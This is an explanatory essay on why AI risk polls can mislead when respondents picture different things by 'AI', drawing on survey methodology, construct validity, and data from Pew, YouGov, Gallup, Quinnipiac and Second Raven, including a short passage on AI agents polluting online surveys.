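# What AI risk surveys measure when respondents mean different things by "AI"

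## How a poll question can miss what it is meant to measure

In surveys of AI risk, members of the public or specialists say how dangerous they think artificial intelligence (AI) is. They may be asked whether it will do more harm than good, whether it worries them, or whether it could one day threaten human survival. Polling firms, universities, think tanks and governments run these surveys, and the results are used in news coverage, lobbying and policy. The review *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies, the oldest from 2014. Most of the public-opinion questions in the database are about AI in general rather than a particular use.

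The term "AI" covers chatbots, face recognition, self-driving cars, software that recommends videos, and machines that nobody has built yet. Dreksler and colleagues note that even experts can disagree about what counts. A respondent who is asked about AI may well answer about something narrower than AI in general. The thing a respondent has in mind when reading a word such as "AI" is the word's *referent*, and a pollster can't know what it was without asking.

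Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a survey in which 57% of US adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, 26% as medium, and 6% as low or very low, while 11% were not sure. Two people could give opposite answers to that question even if they agree about the risks. One uses a chatbot to tidy up emails, thinks of that, and ticks "low". The other has been reading about machines that escape their makers' control, thinks of those, and ticks "very high". If the survey had asked about each kind of AI by name, both people might have said that the email helper is harmless and the runaway machine is not.

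Pew asked people the main reason for their rating of AI's risks, and the answers varied widely. Of those who rated the risks high, 27% wrote about people losing skills and human connection, 18% about false information, 17% about whether anyone can control AI, and 11% about crime and other malicious uses. A schoolteacher worried about children's curiosity, while a man in his sixties expected the technology to develop too fast to be regulated. The percentages don't show how many people had each kind of AI in mind, because the same chatbot could both dull a pupil's curiosity and produce false news. But the teacher and the man in his sixties were probably thinking of different systems.

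### Construct validity

Psychologists ran into the general form of this problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. Such a test yields a score, but nobody can compare the score with the anxiety itself. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic treatment of the problem, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In the case of a poll, construct validity is the degree to which a question measures the attitude or belief that its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state, as definitely as possible, how valid a test was, rather than certify it as valid.

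Two of their examples apply almost unchanged to polls. In the first, a test is supposed to measure mathematical competence, but observation shows that many students misread the questions, so a low score may reflect poor reading instead. The second concerns the people who use the test. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one of them that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. Readers of a poll on "AI risk" face the same problem if some take the phrase to mean loss of control over powerful machines and others take it to mean forged videos.

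A question can also miss what it is meant to measure when all respondents mean the same thing by "AI", because worry, belief and expectation are different attitudes. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of recent surveys for Our World in Data, restates this as 73% believing that such a risk exists. Most of the 73% probably do believe this, since few people worry about what they think is impossible. But some of the 25% who were unconcerned may also believe the risk exists, and neither figure shows how likely respondents think the catastrophe is.

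Dreksler and colleagues found that polls on broad attitudes to AI mostly lack established, consistent ways to measure a given construct, and that few of the measures in use have been tested much for validity.

### Where the error enters

The usual account of how people answer survey questions has four steps. Roger Tourangeau, a survey methodologist, set them out in one of the *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues on survey research and the cognitive sciences. A respondent has to understand the question (comprehension), recall relevant facts (retrieval), use them to form a view if the question requires one (judgment), and choose an answer from those offered (response).

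Each step can fail on its own. Tourangeau gives the example of asking whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. Respondents may take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the last one. They may remember two similar visits as one, misjudge how long ago a visit was, or leave out a visit that embarrasses them. The steps also don't always happen in order, and some people settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question.

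A respondent answering a question about AI risk has to settle what "AI" refers to (comprehension), recall what they know about it, perhaps from a news story, a film or a conversation with a chatbot (retrieval), use this material to form a view of the danger (judgment), and fit that view to an option such as "high" or "medium" (response). A respondent can carry out the last three steps correctly and still give an answer about the wrong thing, so differing referents are mainly a problem of comprehension. The boundary with retrieval is blurry, since someone may know that "AI" covers many things and yet think only of the chatbot because it came to mind first. The distinction matters in practice because a definition can correct a misunderstanding more easily than it can displace a vivid memory.

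*Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors*, by Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues, distinguishes two comprehension problems in a study of the everyday words "residence" and "disability". First, a survey may use a word in a technical sense while respondents apply its ordinary sense without noticing the difference. Second, respondents may struggle to apply the word to borderline cases, whichever sense they have adopted. Both problems can arise with "AI". A pollster may mean any system that learns from data while the respondent means a talking assistant, and a respondent who understands the broad meaning may still be unsure whether it includes a spelling checker.

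How people interpret a short question depends heavily on the context they bring to it. Tourangeau cites Thoreau's sentence about borrowing an axe and going down to the woods, and notes that readers would guess a different purpose if the borrower were Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. A one-line question about "AI" gives hardly any context, so respondents supply their own, which varies from person to person. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults use AI chatbots, so about half can draw on first-hand experience of this kind of AI.

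Pollsters can supply context themselves, either with a definition or, unintentionally, through earlier questions. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records that Pew's 2021 question about whether AI makes people feel excited or concerned began with a sentence about programs that learn human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Later rounds left that sentence out. Tourangeau cites a finding that answers about general happiness can change when a question about marriage comes first. One explanation is that people then take the general question to cover everything except marriage. Similarly, if a general question about AI follows several about chatbots, people could take it to cover everything except chatbots.

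### Referent, framing or opinion

Two people, or two polls, can give different answers about AI for three reasons. The respondents may have different referents, meaning that they take "AI" to refer to different things. There may be a framing effect, in which the way a question is put changes the answers even though it asks about the same thing. Or the respondents may have a real difference of opinion, in which they consider the same thing under the same wording and judge it differently. Most readers of a poll believe they are seeing a real difference of opinion.

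The answer options alone can produce a framing effect. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited about AI. In June 2026, 37% chose that option, 52% were more concerned, and 9% were more excited. Roser reports that a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 found 55% expecting AI to do more harm than good and 34% expecting more good. Part of the gap between 9% and 34% presumably comes from Quinnipiac's lack of a middle option, and part from the difference between being excited about AI and expecting it to do good, so it would be rash to conclude that Quinnipiac's respondents viewed AI much more favorably.

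Framing and referent are hard to separate in practice, as an old experiment on welfare spending illustrates. The General Social Survey, a long-running US study, asked some respondents about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "assistance to the poor". In 1985, 19.3% said that the country spent too little on welfare, and 64.7% said that it spent too little on assistance to the poor. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, found an average gap of 39 points across surveys by several organisations. The gap could be a framing effect, with one policy under two names, or the two phrases could bring different things to mind. Racial attitudes were tied about equally to both versions, so racial connotations could not explain the gap. Attitudes to taxes did differ between the versions. In 1984, opponents of more "welfare" spending tended to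 call their own taxes too high, while opponents of more spending on "the poor" tended slightly the other way. Smith concluded that "welfare" also brings waste and bureaucracy to mind. The evidence for this is modest (the link between welfare and taxes vanished in 1985, though it held in four of six surveys), but if Smith is right, the two groups were not judging quite the same thing.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. In *Measurement*, an account of how ageing affects self-reports, Schwarz warns that when older and younger people report different attitudes, the gap can reflect a real difference in attitudes, a difference in how they arrive at their answers, or an unknown mixture of the two.

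### The topline as a mixture

A little algebra makes it clearer when differing referents do harm. The topline is the overall percentage that a poll reports for a question. Sort the respondents by referent and number the referents *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *w_k* be the share of respondents who have referent *k* in mind, and *p_k* the share of *those* respondents who agree with the statement, or who rate the risk high. The topline *P* is then

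*P* = Σ *w_k* × *p_k*, with the shares *w_k* adding up to 1.

In an invented example, half the respondents think of a chatbot, and 30% of them rate the risk high. The other half think of a future machine that outperforms people at everything, and 84% of them rate the risk high. The topline is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 84 = 57%, the same as Pew's, but it describes neither half. If some people's attention then shifts, so that 70% think of the chatbot and 30% of the future machine, the topline falls to about 46%, with *p_k* unchanged in each group. A newspaper would report that fear of AI had dropped by eleven points, even if nobody had changed their mind about either kind of AI.

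The size of the error depends on what the pollster wanted to know. Suppose the aim was to learn what the public thinks of chatbots and, for simplicity, that the two halves differ only in what they take "AI" to mean. The right answer is then 30%, and the poll is off by *w*₂ × (*p*₂ − *p*₁) = 0.5 × 54 = 27 points. The error would be zero if nobody thought of the future machine, or if both groups were equally worried, however many people were in each. So to show that a poll is wrong, one needs evidence that people picture different things and that their answers differ depending on what they picture.

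The simplifying assumption will often be false. People who think of runaway machines when they read "AI" may already be anxious people, so *p*₂, the share of them who are worried, may be higher than the share a pollster would find by getting everybody to think of runaway machines.

The error also has limits, because *P* is a weighted average and must lie between the lowest and highest *p_k*. If majorities are worried under every referent, the topline will show a majority whatever the mixture. Roser compares five US surveys from 2026, all with random samples, differently worded questions and more negative than positive answers. Their agreement is good evidence that the negative lean does not depend on one pollster's phrasing. It is weaker evidence that the lean does not depend on what respondents take "AI" to mean. All five surveys asked the same public about AI as a whole within a few months,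 so they may well have picked up much the same mixture of referents, and therefore much the same error.

Interviewing more people does not remove this error. Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents. Pew's June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 points; with nine times as many respondents, the margin would be about 0.6. But a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of *P*, the mixture. In the invented example, the estimate would get closer to 57%, which is 27 points from the figure the poll was meant to measure. Weighting the sample to match the population by age or education does not remove the error either, because people of the same age and education can still mean different things by "AI".

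Misreadings can cancel out by luck, with some pushing the figure up and others down. Mockabee and Bishop (2011), in *Comparability of Measurement in Public Opinion Polls*, argue that there is no reason to count on this, because events and news coverage push many people's reading of a word in the same direction at once. They regard this systematic error as equivalent to a change in the question's wording. They argue from examples such as "big government" and presidential approval, and do not estimate how big the error usually is. AI polls offer an obvious candidate. Using identical wording, Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer. Either people grew more worried about the same things (*p_k* rose), or different things came to mind (*w_k* shifted), or both. The overall percentages alone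 are not enough to determine which.

### What the methods can find out

One of researchers' three main tools for interpreting a poll's headline result is the split-ballot experiment, in which random parts of the sample get different wordings of a question. Any difference in their answers beyond chance must come from the wording. The experiment cannot by itself show what respondents had in mind or which wording is the better measure.

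In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks people how they understood a question and reached their answer, using follow-up questions called probes, such as "What do you think this term means?" These interviews can uncover readings that no pollster had thought of, but they cannot show how common those readings are, because a typical study has only 20 to 50 hand-picked people, according to the CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing*, a guide from the US public health agency. They can also make a question look better than it is. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong point out in *Cognitive Interviewing* that people in a laboratory are likely to think harder than people answering an ordinary survey.

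Pollsters can put an open-ended question, which respondents answer in their own words, to a full national sample and so roughly estimate the shares *w_k*. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, recommend adding a few such questions to ordinary surveys, at little cost, to learn how respondents understand the questions. An open-ended question cannot show what people who leave it blank mean by "AI", and *Design of multiple open-ended probes in cognitive online pretests using web probing* notes that open questions go unanswered more often, probably because they take more effort.

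## What people say "AI" is

Pew Research Center first asked people what they take "AI" to mean in February 2026, when 5,119 US adults named, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, counting both general answers and brand names. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Images and videos made up 7% of answers, and 6% named language models or generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images, audio or video.

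Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the full list of categories. Fewer than 0.5% of respondents thought first of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, and fewer than 0.5% thought first of driverless cars. The list has no category for a future machine that outperforms people at everything. A few of the respondents counted under robots and science fiction (8%) or "other" (16%) may have had one in mind, but it can't have been a common first thought.

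These figures are the closest thing to national estimates of the shares *w_k* in the topline formula, but they are incomplete. They identify no referent for 28% of the sample, because 16% fell under "other", 8% gave no answer, and 4% offered a negative opinion instead of a technology. Still, no single referent comes close to a majority. Even counted together, chatbots, generative AI, and images and videos make up only 42%.

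Pew's respondents also answered without being given a definition. Through 2025, Pew introduced its question about how much people had heard of AI with a sentence about speech and pictures, much like the one in its 2021 question on excitement and concern. It dropped the sentence in 2026. The share who had heard "a lot" hardly changed (47% in 2025, 48% in 2026), but the sentence might well have affected what people thought of as AI when they answered the next question.

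### Robots, chatbots and the wording of the question

Robots were a much more common answer in August 2023, when YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens to pick their first association with AI from a list of ten. Robotic automation systems were the most common choice at 20%, ahead of text-generation tools (13%) and customer support chatbots (10%). People aged 45 and over were most likely to pick robotics, while younger adults leaned toward text-generation tools.

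Robotics led partly because YouGov listed two similar kinds of program separately. Text-generation tools and support chatbots are both, more or less, programs that people exchange text with, and together they drew 23%, compared with 20% for robotics. Before showing the list, YouGov asked the same people for their first association in their own words, and the most common themes were chatbots, robots and virtual assistants.

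People also often associated AI with robots before ChatGPT. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a UK survey from the late 2010s that asked people who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, while 42% gave what the researchers considered a plausible definition, in which computers do something like learning or making decisions. Roughly 300 others who had heard of AI gave no description. The researchers interpreted the 25% as thinking that AI *meant* robots, a slightly stronger claim than that they mentioned robots. They worried that people who imagine AI with a body will think about killer robots and overlook problems such as biased algorithms.

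The three surveys differ in country, question and answer format, and any of these differences could explain why the figures for robots drop from 25% to 20% to 8%. For example, a person describing AI to a friend could mention both a robot and a computer, whereas Pew asked only for the first type that came to mind. People may also now think of chatbots instead of robots, but the figures alone can't establish this.

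### What counts as AI, and what sort of thing it is

Someone who thinks first of a chatbot may still agree that a self-driving car is AI. In a second poll that August, YouGov described ten technologies that could all reasonably count as AI and asked whether each was an example of it. The share who said yes was 76% for a chatbot that answers customers' questions, 69% for a self-driving car, 63% for a tool that helps doctors analyze medical images, and only 46% for a fitness tracker that analyzes exercise and sleep. People therefore disagree about how much the term covers as well as about its most typical example, so a question about "AI in daily life" includes more technologies for some respondents than for others.

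YouGov's polls also suggest that opinions depend on the kind of AI. Asked about AI in general, 37% of respondents expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative and 21% mostly or entirely positive. Respondents viewed particular kinds slightly more favorably. A majority expected translation tools to do more good than harm, and opinion was split about evenly on the others, including the least popular (self-driving vehicles, support chatbots and facial recognition).

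That result is odd if "AI in general" is just a mixture of the kinds on YouGov's list, since people should not view the mixture more negatively than every kind in it. Either many people had something worse in mind that was not on the list, or people judge the bare term "AI" more harshly than the same technology described concretely, which would be a framing effect. YouGov's figures don't show which explanation is right.

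Cave and colleagues found larger differences when they described eight possible futures to every respondent. Only 13% were concerned about AI making daily life easier by doing more tasks, compared with 45% about computers becoming more powerful than people and 51% about people relying too much on machines and machines replacing humans in jobs and relationships.

People can also agree on the technology but disagree about its nature. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American organization that studies how to explain social issues to the public, describes a pilot survey that asked 250 people to define AI in their own words. Their answers had four themes: AI imitates human intelligence; humans create it and it needs their input; it is computation; it is a sentient, autonomous entity. A person who regards a chatbot as sentient and one who regards it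 as arithmetic could both name ChatGPT as AI and expect quite different dangers from it. The institute gives no percentages for the themes and collected no demographic data. The pilot took place before experiments from 2022 and 2023, so its results are older than the publication date suggests.

The pilot also tested whether a definition would help. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions at random, and rated the statements again. All five definitions described AI as finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data, and two added that it lacks some human ability, such as consciousness. Afterwards, only 21% said their understanding of AI had changed, and most of the others presumably went on thinking about AI much as before. Average understanding improved on the institute's measure, but the measure partly repeats the definitions, since one of the nine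 statements is that AI is designed to search for patterns in data. Everyone read a definition, so there was no comparison group to show how much ratings shift when people simply answer the same questions twice.

### Metaphors for AI

The largest collection of ordinary people's ideas about AI comes from *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp. They asked US adults for the best metaphor for how AI works, because people often struggle to describe their view of a complicated technology and the researchers hoped a comparison would come more easily. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" and were told there were no wrong answers. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing, through Prolific, a website where people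 take part in studies for pay, and collected 11,790 valid metaphors.

To sort the metaphors, the researchers first deleted words such as "AI" that nearly every answer contained. A language model then turned each metaphor into a list of 768 numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings got similar lists. The researchers compressed each list to 20 numbers and ran a clustering program, which groups similar items and leaves out those that don't fit any group. It put about 80% of the metaphors into 50 clusters. The team discussed and merged these until everyone agreed on 20 "dominant metaphors". For example, they combined answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef combining ingredients, and named the group "synthesizer". They then compared each leftover metaphor with the average of every group and added it to the most similar one if the similarity was above 0.6, where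 1 is a perfect match. This brought the share of metaphors in a group to about 90%. Both the merging and the cutoff were judgment calls, so another team might have arrived at a somewhat different 20.

The table gives 14 of the 20, with the direction in which each one's share moved over the period.

| AI is like | Share of metaphors | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| a tool (calculator, engine, hammer) | 10% | no clear trend |
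| a brain | 10% | no clear trend |
| a search engine | 9% | falling |
| an assistant | 8% | rising |
| a robot | 8% | rising |
| a computer | 7% | falling |
| a genie, wizard or fortune-teller | 4% | no clear trend |
| a mirror | 4% | falling |
| a child | 4% | rising |
| a synthesizer | 3% | falling |
| a teacher | 3% | rising |
| a friend | 2% | rising |
| a god | 1% | rising |
| a thief | 0.5% | no clear trend |

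The most common idea of AI accounts for about a tenth of the answers, so none is dominant in the ordinary sense. "Tool" and "brain" are equally popular, although they suggest opposite things about whether AI thinks for itself. Answers within the same group also vary quite a bit. The "God" group includes an answer comparing AI to the biggest threat to human existence apart from nuclear proliferation, and the folklore group includes both fairy godmothers and the Antichrist.

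The researchers also scored every metaphor for human-likeness, warmth (seeming friendly and well-meaning) and competence. For human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" was more probable than "it" in place of "AI". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher". For warmth, they averaged the lists of numbers for warm words, subtracted the average for cold words, and measured how far each metaphor pointed in the resulting direction. They did the same for competence. Some of the warmth results are strange, with "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" both scored as warm.

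### How far metaphors predict trust

If a person's idea of AI shapes their attitude to it, the metaphor they use for AI should help predict that attitude. Cheng and colleagues measured trust by agreement with three statements: that AI's output will be accurate, that AI will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be safe and secure to use. They measured willingness to adopt AI with five questions, such as whether people would depend on its decisions or share their feelings with it. None of these items measures perceived risk, though the statement about safety comes close.

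Age, gender, ethnicity, frequency of AI use and date together explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3 and 2 percentage points. The scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence added 6 and 5 more, for totals of 21% and 18% after rounding. The researchers cite these totals when they write that the metaphors and scores "strongly predict" both attitudes, but demographics, date and frequency of AI use account for over half of each total.

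A person's metaphor for AI only weakly predicts how much they trust it. "Thief" was linked to low trust, and "brain" and "god" to high trust. But only 57 people compared AI to a thief, and a group that small can't explain much of the variation in trust among thousands. This slightly eases the worry that polls are distorted when respondents have different things in mind, but metaphors don't identify those things well. A calculator and a car engine are both "tools", and either could stand for a chatbot or a factory system.

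### Differences over time and by age

The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the study and average warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Because the researchers asked a new sample the same question each month, this is better evidence of change than a comparison between different pollsters. The metaphor "robot" also became more common, so chatbots did not simply replace robots in people's descriptions of AI.

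But the samples also changed. Between May 2023 and February 2024, the share of white participants fell from 74% to 56%, and the share of men fell from 50% to 41%. Women and non-white participants gave more human-like metaphors on average, so the change in the sample could explain part of the rise in human-likeness. The researchers considered every month's sample nationally representative, which is hard to reconcile with shifts this large unless they used weighting to correct for them.

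Older participants trusted AI more than younger ones, were more willing to adopt it, and described it as more human-like but less competent. They were more likely to compare it to a friend, while younger participants more often chose a search engine, genie, mirror, animal or child. The higher trust surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found that trust falls with age. But "older" here means roughly 38 and up, as the average participant was 37.6 years old. The result is weak evidence about people over 65, who made up no more than about 3% of the monthly samples for which figures are clear. Those few had also signed up to do paid studies online, whereas Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that only 23% of people 65 and over use chatbots, compared with 66% of adults under 30.

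### When a machine fills in the survey

Cheng and colleagues discarded 276 answers for closely resembling ChatGPT's answers to the same task. They had blocked copying and pasting, but participants could still have retyped a chatbot's answer. A filter like this misses machine-written text that does not sound like ChatGPT, and it may remove answers from people who thought of the same cliché themselves.

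AI agents can now complete an entire survey without a person typing anything. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested this on a questionnaire that asked for free associations with "artificial intelligence". Some agents cost nothing to run beyond hardware and electricity. Every type of agent failed at least one of the checks meant to catch it, but no single check caught them all. The open-ended answers best distinguished agents from people, differing far more than the ratings or timing did.

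Estimates of how many online respondents are AI agents remain low for most platforms, and nearly all the surveys described here predate the cheapest agents. But Rilla and colleagues warn that current estimates are a poor guide to the future because agents now cost less to run. Fake respondents would distort rare answers the most. A hundred of them would barely affect the share of "tool" among 11,790 metaphors, but if they all wrote "thief", that word's share would nearly triple. Pew's panel is probably safer than Prolific, because people can't sign themselves up for it.

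### From an association to an answer about risk

Even a genuine answer may reveal more about a person's attitude than about what they have in mind. Someone who calls AI a thief and someone who calls it an assistant may both be thinking of ChatGPT. Calling it a thief already expresses distrust, so the link between that metaphor and low trust comes partly from measuring the same attitude twice. Plainer questions have this problem too. In the UK survey, 12% of descriptions contained hopes or fears, and 36 people wrote only something like "scary" or "creepy", which doesn't show what they were thinking of. People who are thinking of the same thing may also attach different meanings to it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) notes that the same social media feed may excite an investor and alarm a parent.

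What people first associate with AI depends on the question they are asked. Pew asked what type of AI comes to mind and did not mention danger. A person whose first association is ChatGPT may well think of the Terminator when asked whether AI threatens human survival. The shares *w_k* can therefore differ between questions, even for the same people on the same day, so one cannot simply use Pew's 29% for chatbots in the formula for a poll on extinction. A question about extinction seems likely to shift people from chatbots toward robots or future machines, but it is hard to guess how strongly, particularly as Gallup has found in interviews that people tend to equate AI with chatbots.

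The formula also assigns each respondent one referent, but a person may have both a chatbot and a film robot in mind, or nothing definite. A pollster could find out by asking what people were thinking of immediately after the question about risk. Cave and colleagues instead asked people to describe AI first, then showed everyone a definition before asking about hopes and fears. People may or may not still have been thinking of the robots in their descriptions when they said how concerned they were.

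## Interviews about how people arrive at their answers

Before the polling company Gallup added questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, it tested drafts on 48 people and asked how they had understood them. Microsoft is Gallup's partner for the AI questions. Lau and Nugroho describe this testing in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. The interviews took place in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025, and included both people who used AI and people who did not.

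Gallup often tests new questions with cognitive interviews like these. Carlson explains in *Gallup's Approach to Cognitive Interviews* that one aim is to catch words that people interpret differently. In this case, the word was "AI".

### Gallup's search for a definition

The interviewers first asked people what AI meant to them, without giving examples. Participants mostly talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a general name for AI, even when they meant another tool.

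Lau and Nugroho sum this up as people equating AI with generative AI. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 48 interviews, and Pew's national survey of Americans a few months later only partly supports it, since fewer than half of the first associations there fit that description. It is also unclear whether Gallup's participants would have denied that a smart speaker is AI or just didn't think of it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, most people called a self-driving car AI when asked.

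Gallup wanted everyone to answer about the same thing, so it experimented with definitions. One described AI as enabling computers and other devices "to do things that usually require human thinking". In every country this definition confused people more than it helped. Lau and Nugroho don't explain why, but the definition is hard to apply because it also covers pocket calculators and car satnavs. Someone who already had a clear idea of ChatGPT might well become less sure what the interviewer was asking about.

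Other pollsters have used similar sentences, as Pew did until 2026. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, began its definition with tasks that "normally require human intelligence". It then gave examples, which may have helped: self-driving cars, photo apps that recognize faces, and apps that recommend music and films.

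Gallup's final definition drops the abstract part. It lists common uses (writing text, creating images, audio and video, and answering questions) and names specific tools, which vary by country. This should be much easier to understand, but it narrows the subject. Almost all the uses Gallup lists are things that chatbots and image generators do, whereas none of the Wisconsin examples is a chatbot. People following the two definitions could therefore rate entirely different technologies.

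How narrow a question is can change the result a great deal, even if nobody misunderstands it. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* gives an example from the US Census Bureau, which used to ask businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services. By late 2025 about 10% said yes. That November the bureau began asking about any business function, and the figure rose to 17% because firms could now count marketing, administration and finance. The firms had answered the earlier question correctly, but it was a mistake to read the 10% as the share of firms using AI at all. Readers of the World Poll could make a similar mistake if they take its results to cover face recognition or future machines.

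The World Poll will also ask whether people have heard of AI, and those who haven't will skip the questions about AI use and attitudes. Gallup was less sure what to do about people who know of AI but don't use it. They are common even in rich countries. Pew found that about half of US adults don't use chatbots. Many nonusers in the interviews gave reasoned answers, and one in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Lau and Nugroho find this encouraging but want to see the full poll results before drawing firm conclusions.

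### Hopeful, worried or both

One draft question asked people whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried when they thought about the future. It drew fuller and more thoughtful responses than the other general questions about AI, but many participants wouldn't choose between the two. An Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A British participant was fairly relaxed about their own prospects but worried about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. Another Indian participant thought AI might improve in future but could ruin lives for now.

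A South African businessman was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his fifteenth employee, but uneasy about job losses in his country. He was also afraid that AI would kill people, because he believed it knows how they think and where they are weak. He may have been thinking of ChatGPT the whole time, in which case a better definition of AI would not have helped him choose between "hopeful" and "worried". He had difficulty at the judgment and response steps, where he had to combine several feelings and fit them to one of two options. His answer could easily have depended on which feeling came to mind last.

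Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on. The woman who was 70% hopeful can now say she is worried without denying that she is hopeful. But the share who say they are worried will include people who are mainly hopeful, so it can't be compared with the share who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited.

Few other researchers have published cognitive interviews about AI questions. One exception, *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025), describes a questionnaire test in which eight Google software engineers read questions about AI use and attitudes aloud and said what they were thinking as they answered. Google engineers are among the people least likely to be confused by the term "AI", so their interviews are a poor guide to the public's difficulties.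 That leaves Gallup's 48 interviews, which averaged 12 per country and included none in the United States. Lau and Nugroho don't say how many participants had each problem. They also mention no question about extinction or losing control of AI, so nobody has published much on how ordinary people understand such questions.

### Two polls that seemed to disagree

In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research firm Second Raven tried to get similar information from a much larger sample. It wanted to explain why two 2025 polls gave such different impressions of American opinion.

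In March and April 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans under 75 whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", and 42% agreed while 41% disagreed. In June, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven concluded that people were not evaluating the same "AI".

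A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that one question was about benefits and the other about feelings, as in the comparison of Pew with Quinnipiac. Ipsos also asked about feelings, and 64% of its American respondents said that AI products and services made them nervous, compared with 38% who said excited. The same sample was evenly divided on benefits, even though Ipsos used the same phrase for AI in both questions. Second Raven also leaves out the 38% of Pew's respondents who were equally concerned and excited.

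This doesn't account for everything, because Pew also asked people to assess AI's benefits and risks for society, rather than how they felt about it, and the answers were still much more negative than the even split Ipsos found. In Pew's survey, 25% rated the benefits high or very high, compared with 57% for the risks. The wording could also matter, since Pew asked about AI and its effects on society, while Ipsos's question about benefits and drawbacks asked about "products and services" and didn't specify society.

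Ipsos's respondents may also have had quite different products in mind. Among the Americans, 66% said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 44% said they knew which types of products and services use it, and 40% said they did not. Many people therefore judged products that use AI without being sure which ones do.

### The follow-up with 500 Americans

On October 30, 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 US adults, a sample matched to census figures. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most named generative AI tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while others mentioned virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools. Some had been thinking of AI in abstract or futuristic terms.

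The firm found a bigger divide between people who had considered different kinds of effects. Among those who talked only about effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of the sample considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses, surveillance, or large companies keeping most of the gains. Of these, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

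The topline formula works here too, with respondents sorted by what they weighed instead of by referent. If 36% considered society, the remaining 64% considered only individual effects, and the share agreeing should be

*P* = 0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 31 ≈ 51%,

which is close to the reported 50%. The same sum for disagreement gives 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 39 ≈ 20%, which matches exactly. So the firm's figures are consistent, and the topline does combine two groups with very different views. But the sum would come out right however one divided the sample, even into left-handed and right-handed people. It is no evidence that what people were thinking about *caused* their answers.

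Second Raven claims this, writing that the outcomes were "determined entirely by what the respondent was thinking about". "Entirely" can't be right, because people within each group disagreed with each other. The weaker claim, that thinking about society makes people more negative, is plausible, but the study can't establish it because the firm didn't randomly assign people to think about society. Existing worry about AI may have led people to think about society, or something else, such as working in a threatened industry, may have caused both. And because the interview came after the answer, someone who had just disagreed with the statement may have looked for reasons to justify their answer, and job losses are an obvious one.

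The firm predicts that support for AI will fall as more Americans consider its effects on society. If thinking about society changes people's minds by as much as the two groups differ, agreement could fall from 50% to about 31% once everyone does it. But if people think about society because they are already worried, reminding contented users about it might change very little.

The first group was strongly positive, with 62% agreeing, and the second was divided, with 31% agreeing, 39% disagreeing and the rest doing neither, though Second Raven also describes their answers as nearly opposite. The second group had only about 180 people, so its eight-point gap between agreement and disagreement could be due to chance even if the sample were random. The difference in agreement between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

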